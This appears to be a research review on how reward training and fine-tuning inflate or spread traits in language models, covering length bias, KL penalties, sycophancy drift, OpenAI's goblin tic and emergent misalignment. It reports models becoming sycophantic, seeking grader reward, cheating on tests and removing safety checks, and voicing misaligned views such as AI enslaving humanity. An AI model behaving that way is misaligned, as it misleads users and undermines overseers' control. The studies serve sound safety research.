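The raters preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing them in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that most comparisons were hard for the reward model to learn, and that its most confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even when they were wrong. The reward model therefore turned a slight preference for length into a strong one, and training then pushed the language model toward longer answers.

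They also tested a peaked reward, replacing the reward model with a formula that used only length, 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|. They chose the target length L to allow longer answers without making them too long.

| Data set | Before training | Learned reward | Target L | Peaked reward, with KL penalty | Peaked reward, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 156 | 118 | 167 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 120 | 98 | 163 |
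| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 250 | 252 | 248 |

With the KL penalty, the peaked reward behaved much as the warmth example predicts. Average length fell short of the target on two data sets and almost exactly matched it on the third. Without the penalty, average length overshot the target by 7 per cent on WebGPT and by 36 per cent on RLCD. The ideal solution without a penalty would make every answer exactly L tokens long, so these two models can't have reached it. A peaked reward makes overshoot less likely, but an imperfect training run can still miss the target.

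Measured against the same targets, the learned reward overshot badly only on WebGPT. It went slightly past the target on Stack Exchange and fell short on RLCD. The extra length on WebGPT seems to have helped very little. Simulated raters preferred the 230-token answers to the original model's in 58 per cent of comparisons, and the 118-token answers in 56 per cent.

More recent models can show the same inflation. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with the common algorithm GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model did not need longer answers to improve.

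However, reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7 per cent of the time when it was the verbose one, but only 49.5 per cent when it was the concise one. A newer model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, did better when the correct solution was concise (81.2 per cent) than when it was verbose (56.2 per cent). Training against the newer model might make maths answers too short.

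The same process can inflate other traits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

### When do people prefer a middle level?

Economists call a preference single-peaked if a person has one ideal level and likes options less the further they are from it. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) suggests that such preferences arise naturally when people answer survey questions on a numerical scale. They seem plausible for warmth, formality and length too, since most people can imagine an answer that is too warm, too formal or too long. They fit factual accuracy poorly because readers rarely want less of it, so a reward that always rises with accuracy matches what readers want.

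The evidence on length shows how a real peak can go unnoticed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after controlling for other features and for which model wrote the answer. A text search found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24 per cent of participants and for shorter ones from only 7 per cent. The search missed many indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

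But the median answer had only 57 words, so many of these people may have seen answers shorter than their ideal. The analysis also fitted a single upward or downward trend to the logarithm of length, so it couldn't have found a peak. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn that longer is better, with few examples showing where that stops being true.

The peak also differs from person to person. In the same data, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. If the ideal is 4 for half of a model's users and 6 for the other half, averaging their quadratic rewards gives a peak at 5, which is neither group's ideal.

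The best length can also differ between questions. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), satisfaction rose with conversation length for questions that invited discussion, while participants found direct answers appropriate for factual ones. A reward model takes both the question and the answer as input, so it can in principle learn a different best length for each kind of question, but only if the data include answers that are too long as well as too short.

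### When does a KL penalty or early stopping prevent overshoot?

In the warmth example, a developer can hit the target by choosing β = 2, even with a reward that always rises. Stopping a run early can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its base policy, so a KL penalty gave the same gold score as early stopping at a given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

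When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 to 120 tokens, but the average RLCD answer barely changed, going from 94 to 97. Simulated raters preferred the shorter WebGPT answers to the longer ones in only 45 per cent of comparisons. The KL penalty limits the total change in the model's distribution over answers, so it can hold back improvements along with excess length. Penalising length directly is more selective, but it can push the model towards other faults, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

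A β that works for one model may also be wrong for the next. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a reward model with more widely spread scores moves the policy further at the same β. The shift also depends on how much the base policy's outputs vary. If the standard deviation of warmth in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, the reward that always rises would move the mean by 2.25 × β, and β = 2 would give a mean of 7.5 instead of 5.

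KL divergence alone is not a reliable sign of over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, whereas training without a reference policy often over-optimised. In the runs without a reference policy, two Pythia models moved far from their starting points without immediately collapsing, but a third over-optimised severely at a similar KL divergence. A developer therefore has to measure the trait, or the quality of the answers, to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best stopping point likewise requires a sample of answers with both true and proxy scores.

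*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an enormous average reward by giving a few answers that the reward model wildly overrates, while staying close to its base policy and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty improves the model without limit.

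The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, which makes the extreme failure less likely. But the reassuring part of their result doesn't apply to a trait with a best level, because quality can't keep rising past that level. If a reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping, the model's errors grow as true quality falls.

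## Why does rewarding one trait change others?

Reward training makes high-scoring answers more common, so any traits those answers tend to share become more common too. Suppose a reward model's scores depend only on warmth, but a language model's warmer answers also tend to agree with the user. Training for warmth will then make the model agree more often, even though agreement has no effect on the score. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this side effect.

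### The covariance rule

The formula uses the covariance of two quantities, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. Covariance equals their correlation times the standard deviation of each.

Idealised RLHF multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) ÷ Z, so the new average of a trait is the base policy's average of trait × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives an exact expression for the change:

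change in average trait = covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

The covariance covers the base policy's answers to a single prompt. At a low dose, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward and Z is close to 1, which gives a simpler rule:

change in average trait ≈ β × covariance(trait, reward)

The trait doesn't have to cause the high reward. It only has to be more common among high-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones.

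In the earlier warmth example, the reward rises by 1 per unit of warmth. Suppose a second trait, agreement with the user, also has a standard deviation of 1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with warmth. The covariance with the reward is then 1 for warmth and 0.5 for agreement. If the two traits are jointly normal, the simpler rule is exact at every dose, so warmth rises by β and agreement by half of β.

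At β = 2, average warmth reaches its target of exactly 5, but average agreement also rises by 1, to a level that would have been in the top 16 per cent for the base policy. On Chang and colleagues' measures, miscalibration would be zero and orthogonality about 0.45.

Changing the reward's shape doesn't solve this problem if the reward still depends only on warmth. Training then leaves the distribution of agreement among equally warm answers unchanged, so average agreement rises by half as much as average warmth. The reward that peaks at the target raised average warmth by 1.6 at β = 2, so it would raise average agreement by 0.8. To break the link, a developer has to change how the traits are correlated in the base policy or make the reward depend on agreement too, for example through the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive.

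In this example the covariance stays at 0.5 throughout training. In general it can change as the model's answers change, and the covariance over the current answers sets how fast the trait moves. A covariance measured before training therefore gives the direction of the initial drift, but the drift can later speed up, stop or reverse.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule:

change in average trait = n × covariance(trait, Uⁿ⁻¹)

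Here U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only the ranking of answers matters, so doubling every reward has no effect, although it would in training. In the warmth example, picking the warmest of about 27 answers raises average warmth by 2 and agreement by 1, as training at β = 2 does.

### Why the starting rate matters

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as endorsing a false claim, the exact formula becomes:

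change in rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

The base policy shows the behaviour in a share p of its answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) among answers with and without it. The factor p × (1 − p) is the variance of the behaviour under the base policy. It is largest when p is one half and is zero when the model always or never shows the behaviour.

As an illustration, suppose that every answer endorsing a user's false claim scores 0.5 higher than every answer correcting it.

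| Rate of endorsement before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, will hardly become more sycophantic. This is true when β is low, where a rate of 1 per cent rises by less than one percentage point, but at β = 4 the rate grows almost sevenfold. Under the formula, only a behaviour that the base policy never produces is safe at every value of β.

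The same reward can therefore have very different side effects on different prompts. If a model always names the right capital of France, the reward is unlikely to change that answer much, but it may greatly change how the model answers a difficult medical question to which it already gives sometimes one answer and sometimes the opposite.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers back to the raters. They compare pairs with one answer of each kind. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, its log-odds of winning are log(P ÷ (1 − P)). When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When the formula fits only roughly, agreeing answers still get a higher mean reward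 as long as the average is positive and large enough compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs.

A slight preference can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in every such pair, the gap in reward is 0.2, and training at β = 4 would raise the rate of agreement from 20 to 36 per cent. The raters in the WebGPT data had a similarly slight preference for longer answers.

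However, raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are harmless and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1 per cent of the time. The log-odds of winning are about 0.41 for the harmless answers and −4.6 for the dangerous one, so the average is about −0.1, which slightly favours correction.

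At a very low dose, training on this reward would slightly reduce agreement. At β = 1, a model that had agreed half the time would agree 57 per cent of the time, because training makes the dangerous answers very rare and the other agreeing answers more common. Shapira and colleagues give counterexamples that make both points. Comparing average rewards reliably predicts the direction of drift only when the pressure is weak.

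Raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can seem kinder and more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it, though it would be consistent with OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

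### Does the rule predict what models do?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding signs of a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

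The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. Optimising for the reward should therefore increase sycophancy on the first group and reduce it on the second. Best-of-n sampling confirmed both predictions as n grew.

A model trained on such a reward with reinforcement learning also became more sycophantic overall. This can happen even though the reward favours correction on most prompts, because the overall change depends on the size of each reward gap and on how mixed the model's answers were before training. The 128 answers per prompt came from direct instructions to agree or correct, so they may not resemble what a model would write without them. This weakness is less of a concern because the gaps still predicted the direction of drift for a different model.

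Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, connect the covariance rule to the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology that describes how a population's average traits change under selection. For one training step, they divide each answer's new probability by its old one to get a weight. If the trait is a property of the text itself, then:

change in average trait = covariance(weight, trait)

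With exp(β × reward) ÷ Z as the weight, the Price equation gives the formula of Shapira and colleagues. It also covers real training steps, which only approximate this ideal weighting. Soubki and colleagues compare the side effects to those of a Soviet breeding programme. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations he also got floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

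They tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to a different wrong option.

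After 100 training steps, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs where hints were right 50 per cent of the time, two of the three at 75 per cent, and two of the three at 90 per cent. Hints had almost no influence in the runs at 10 and 25 per cent, or in a control condition without hints. This pattern makes sense because the questions had four options. A model that can't do the arithmetic is right a quarter of the time by guessing, so following hints helps only if they are right more often than that.

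The covariances, added up over training, came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. But some runs within a condition learned to follow hints and others didn't, even though they used the same settings. The covariance before training could not have distinguished these runs. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them, because computing the weights requires the model from after the training step.

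In another test, researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school maths problems. Features that initially correlated positively with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Features unrelated to correctness stayed near their initial levels overall. Most of these changes happened within the first three to five steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Stopping this run early would therefore have given up later accuracy gains without preventing much of the side effect.

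### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental side effect in a commercial product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

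Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", used a system prompt to make the model act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

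The system prompt explained part of the difference, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

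Nobody set out to reward goblins, but answers that mentioned them tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem, which is the condition the covariance rule requires. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the difference, so we can't calculate how much it should have increased goblin mentions. The company also doesn't report a target or a score for playfulness, so it's unclear whether the personality itself overshot. If creature metaphors were one way the model became more playful, the goblins may have been partly an overshoot and partly a side effect.

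The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, OpenAI tracked creature words in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion in both, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The formula of Shapira and colleagues can't explain this because it treats the answers to each prompt as a separate distribution, so a reward under one prompt wouldn't change the answers to other prompts.

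A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so one simple explanation is that training raised its general tendency to write "goblin". Adding the same amount to a rare word's score in every context multiplies its probability by about the same factor, even if its starting rates were very different. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay on training with several objectives, argues that the outcome depends on how easily a model can distinguish its training environments and how much pressure it is under to share circuitry between them. The Nerdy prompt was easy to distinguish, so the model could in principle have learned to use creature words only with that prompt. The equal growth suggests that it shared circuitry instead.

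### Can training on a model's own answers amplify a habit?

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop strengthened the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favours a playful style, and some high-scoring answers contain this tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model generates during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

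Some evidence supports this. A search through the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. However, OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the original reward may also have contributed. OpenAI does not report a training run with the reward but without the reused answers, or the reverse.

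In theory, copying alone should not amplify a trait. If developers sample a model's answers at random and train another copy to reproduce them perfectly, every answer keeps its old probability. Each weight in the Price equation is then 1, so the covariance between the weights and any trait is zero. The trait's average level can rise only if the process favours answers that show more of it, for example when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers.

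Researchers have tested the copying step by itself on open models. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that strongly showed one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical effusiveness they called "bliss". They then sampled its outputs, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the cycle. A language-model judge scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by 15 points and stayed up past the fourth cycle.

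This happened in only 12 of 270 trials when the outputs were free-form documents, and it was also rare when they were chat answers. The trait usually stayed level or faded, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline. When a trait did grow, the text often deteriorated. One superstitiously optimistic model eventually wrote nothing but clovers and sparkle emojis, which a developer would notice quickly.

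The result changed when the researchers trained on comparisons. In each round, they treated the current model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest version. Traits then grew reliably across a wide range of settings. The growth almost disappeared when every round restarted from the original model. Continuing from the latest version was not enough by itself, because ordinary fine-tuning done the same way did not produce the same growth.

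These results suggest that the reward is the more likely cause of the increase in goblin mentions, and that the reused answers mainly carried the habit into later models. However, the experiments used extreme versions of broad traits and training data written entirely by models, while OpenAI was dealing with a few odd words in a much larger and more varied mixture of data. The judge also scored only 12 prompts per trait, so the measurements are noisy.

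OpenAI addressed both possible causes. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added the instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in Codex.

### Which traits spread most easily?

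A trait can also become more common because it was already common when training began. Real training samples answers and reinforces the ones that score well. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 20 per cent and 2 per cent, training will sample and reinforce the first about ten times as often, and its lead will grow. Under the idealised formula, two answers with the same reward would instead keep the same ratio of probabilities at every dose.

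This happens in the simplified model that Soubki and colleagues use to illustrate their theory, where an answer's score changes only when that answer is sampled during training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics and the influence of the starting policy. A playful model could therefore settle on goblins over other metaphors that earned the same reward, just because it used goblins slightly more often at the start.

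A trait that helps on many tasks also gets reinforced more often. If 10,000 training steps are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, a skill that is useful for only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while a habit that raises the reward on all of them gets 10,000. Splitting the same number of steps among more kinds of task widens the gap.

*Physics of RL* applies this idea to reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward instead of just doing the task. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the diversity needed for it to dominate by a roughly constant factor.

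Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework also predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

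A trait that works across environments isn't necessarily harmful. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. The same reasoning may help explain why stylistic habits spread so readily, since a creature metaphor or an extra paragraph can go into an answer on almost any subject.

The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.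 This shows that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers doesn't always make a model favour its grader, but it doesn't refute the finding on o3, because the two models differ in many ways.

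## What does fine-tuning on one trait do to other behaviour?

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy examples, so the examples set a level for the trait. If they are all moderately warm, a model that copies them perfectly will also be moderately warm, however long training continues. The intended trait is therefore less likely to overshoot than under a reward that always increases with the trait. But the examples cover only the prompts in the training set. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, and most of the known errors of fine-tuning are side effects on those prompts.

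### Training five models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, without changing their meaning or factual content. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewrites.

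Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with GPT-2, an old and small language model, by comparing how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after ones such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer. The warmth scores rose sharply during the first two epochs and then levelled off, although training of the open models continued for ten. We would expect a plateau if the training examples limit the trait. However, Ibrahim and colleagues set no target level and compared the warm models with the original models, not with the examples, so their results can't show whether warmth itself overshot.

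The tests for side effects used the warm models from the second epoch and questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After controlling for model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across tasks, and the average relative increase was about 60 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than all four task averages.

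The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives a typical example. Asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The version fine-tuned for warmth invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and presented the escape as an idea supported by declassified documents.

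Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, which changed the gap between warm and original models.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
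| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, and the one behind the last row gives a gap of 6.8 on plain questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The larger gaps for sad and mistaken users are stronger evidence. The original models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief, so warmth training strengthened an existing tendency. Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm false beliefs.

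### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to separate the effect of warmth from that of further training. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the condition, these cold models' error rates were between 13 percentage points lower and 3 points higher than the originals'. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79 per cent of conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported a share of around 90 per cent, before the researchers added a cold version of GPT-4o.

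Answer length explains little of the gap in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models' answers, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and on school maths problems, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have seen a problem in only that one of the five models.

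Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, but less consistently and by a smaller amount than fine-tuning did. When the question contained false beliefs, the loss reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. A fair comparison of the two methods would require the prompted and fine-tuned models to be equally warm.

The study may be weakest in how it separates warmth from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues count "validating language" among the features of warm text, alongside empathy, inclusive pronouns and informality. Validating someone's feelings is different from endorsing their beliefs, but a rewrite can easily blur the two. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the original answers. If GPT-4o softened corrections in others, the models learned part of the side effect from their training examples. The cold rewrites can't rule this out, because a curt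 style gives no reason to soften corrections.

The researchers also measured errors only before training and after the second epoch, so it is unclear whether half an epoch would have given much of the warmth with fewer added errors, or whether errors kept rising after warmth had levelled off. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, since commercial developers may use more elaborate training.

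### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Warmth and agreement are related in ordinary conversation, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity.

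Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Control models trained on matched data didn't show it. Only about one in five of the affected GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tested whether bad advice also causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. A version fine-tuned only on bad advice about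 cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers in the training set were subtly wrong, while with code it took three quarters. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers.

Other kinds of bad training have less effect on behaviour outside the training task. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tests, none gave misaligned answers on the main set of questions, though the models became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Misalignment also stayed below 1 per cent in models trained on incorrect answers written by people, as long as the models remained coherent.

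In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as expected if wrong content matters. But the upvoted answers also caused some, so at least part of the change had another source.

Rates of emergent misalignment also depend on details unrelated to ethics, such as the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it against a second round of risky ones, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared,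 and the risky examples could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent is worth checking for the same problem.

The usual test is also narrow. Rao and colleagues used eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each, and found no strong change on a separate benchmark of harmful requests. A model can therefore give villainous answers to harmless questions without becoming much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

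### Why would a narrow change spread?

Fine-tuning on one trait may change another because the two occur together in the text the model learned from before fine-tuning. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting others, so Ibrahim and colleagues expected warm language and accommodating behaviour to occur together in that text, and increasing one to increase the other. The covariance rule leads to a similar prediction for reward training. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments showed that accuracy fell as predicted, but they did not check whether the two traits occur together in the text.

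In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that became more active in four open models after harmful fine-tuning, then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, which links the features to a kind of human writing. This doesn't prove that models trained without such stories would be immune to emergent misalignment.

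In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of a Claude model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, before the usual training on chats. The finished model misbehaved significantly less often in tests where an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, even though the stories were not written about those situations.

Co-occurrence in human writing can't easily explain every case, though. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers used the insecure-code examples to make a GPT-4.1 model misaligned, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, though no human reader would connect those numbers with bad behaviour.

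A second explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues summarise this idea, called the persona selection model, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Under this model, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Bad car advice is more typical of a reckless or malicious character than of a careful assistant. If training on such advice makes that character more likely, the model also becomes more likely to show the character's other habits.

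Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most on the test questions after harmful fine-tuning, and used each as a steering vector. Of the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and several others activate on sarcasm. Adding the strongest feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues steered open models with single features and got misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

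After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, while the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an online forum post, reports that the persona vectors research also found evidence that models adopt misaligned personas during fine-tuning.

These experiments show that the features can cause misalignment, but calling them "personas" may oversimplify what they do. Steering with the strongest feature led to more illegal recommendations without making answers less factual, whereas one of the sarcasm features did reduce factual accuracy. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may describe the change at a high level without explaining how it happens.

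*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. That could help explain why even the upvoted chemistry answers did some harm. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and training on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, this version had scored only 7 per cent on their measure of misalignment, with the bad answers confined to a few areas. Loss of safety training therefore can't explain the broad change in this version.

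### Is a general change easier to learn than a narrow one?

Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about cars. Work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues suggests that this narrow solution is harder to find in training. Zhang and colleagues summarise the work as showing that general misalignment scores better than narrow misalignment on measures of efficiency and stability. According to the forum post on evaluation, the general solution also consistently reaches a lower training loss, meaning that it predicts the training examples better.

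Fine-tuning a model on examples of bad car advice could lead it to give bad advice on everything. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a character who gives bad advice on everything is 100 times as likely as one who gives bad advice only about cars. The examples fit both characters equally well, so the general one stays 100 times as likely however many examples the developer adds.

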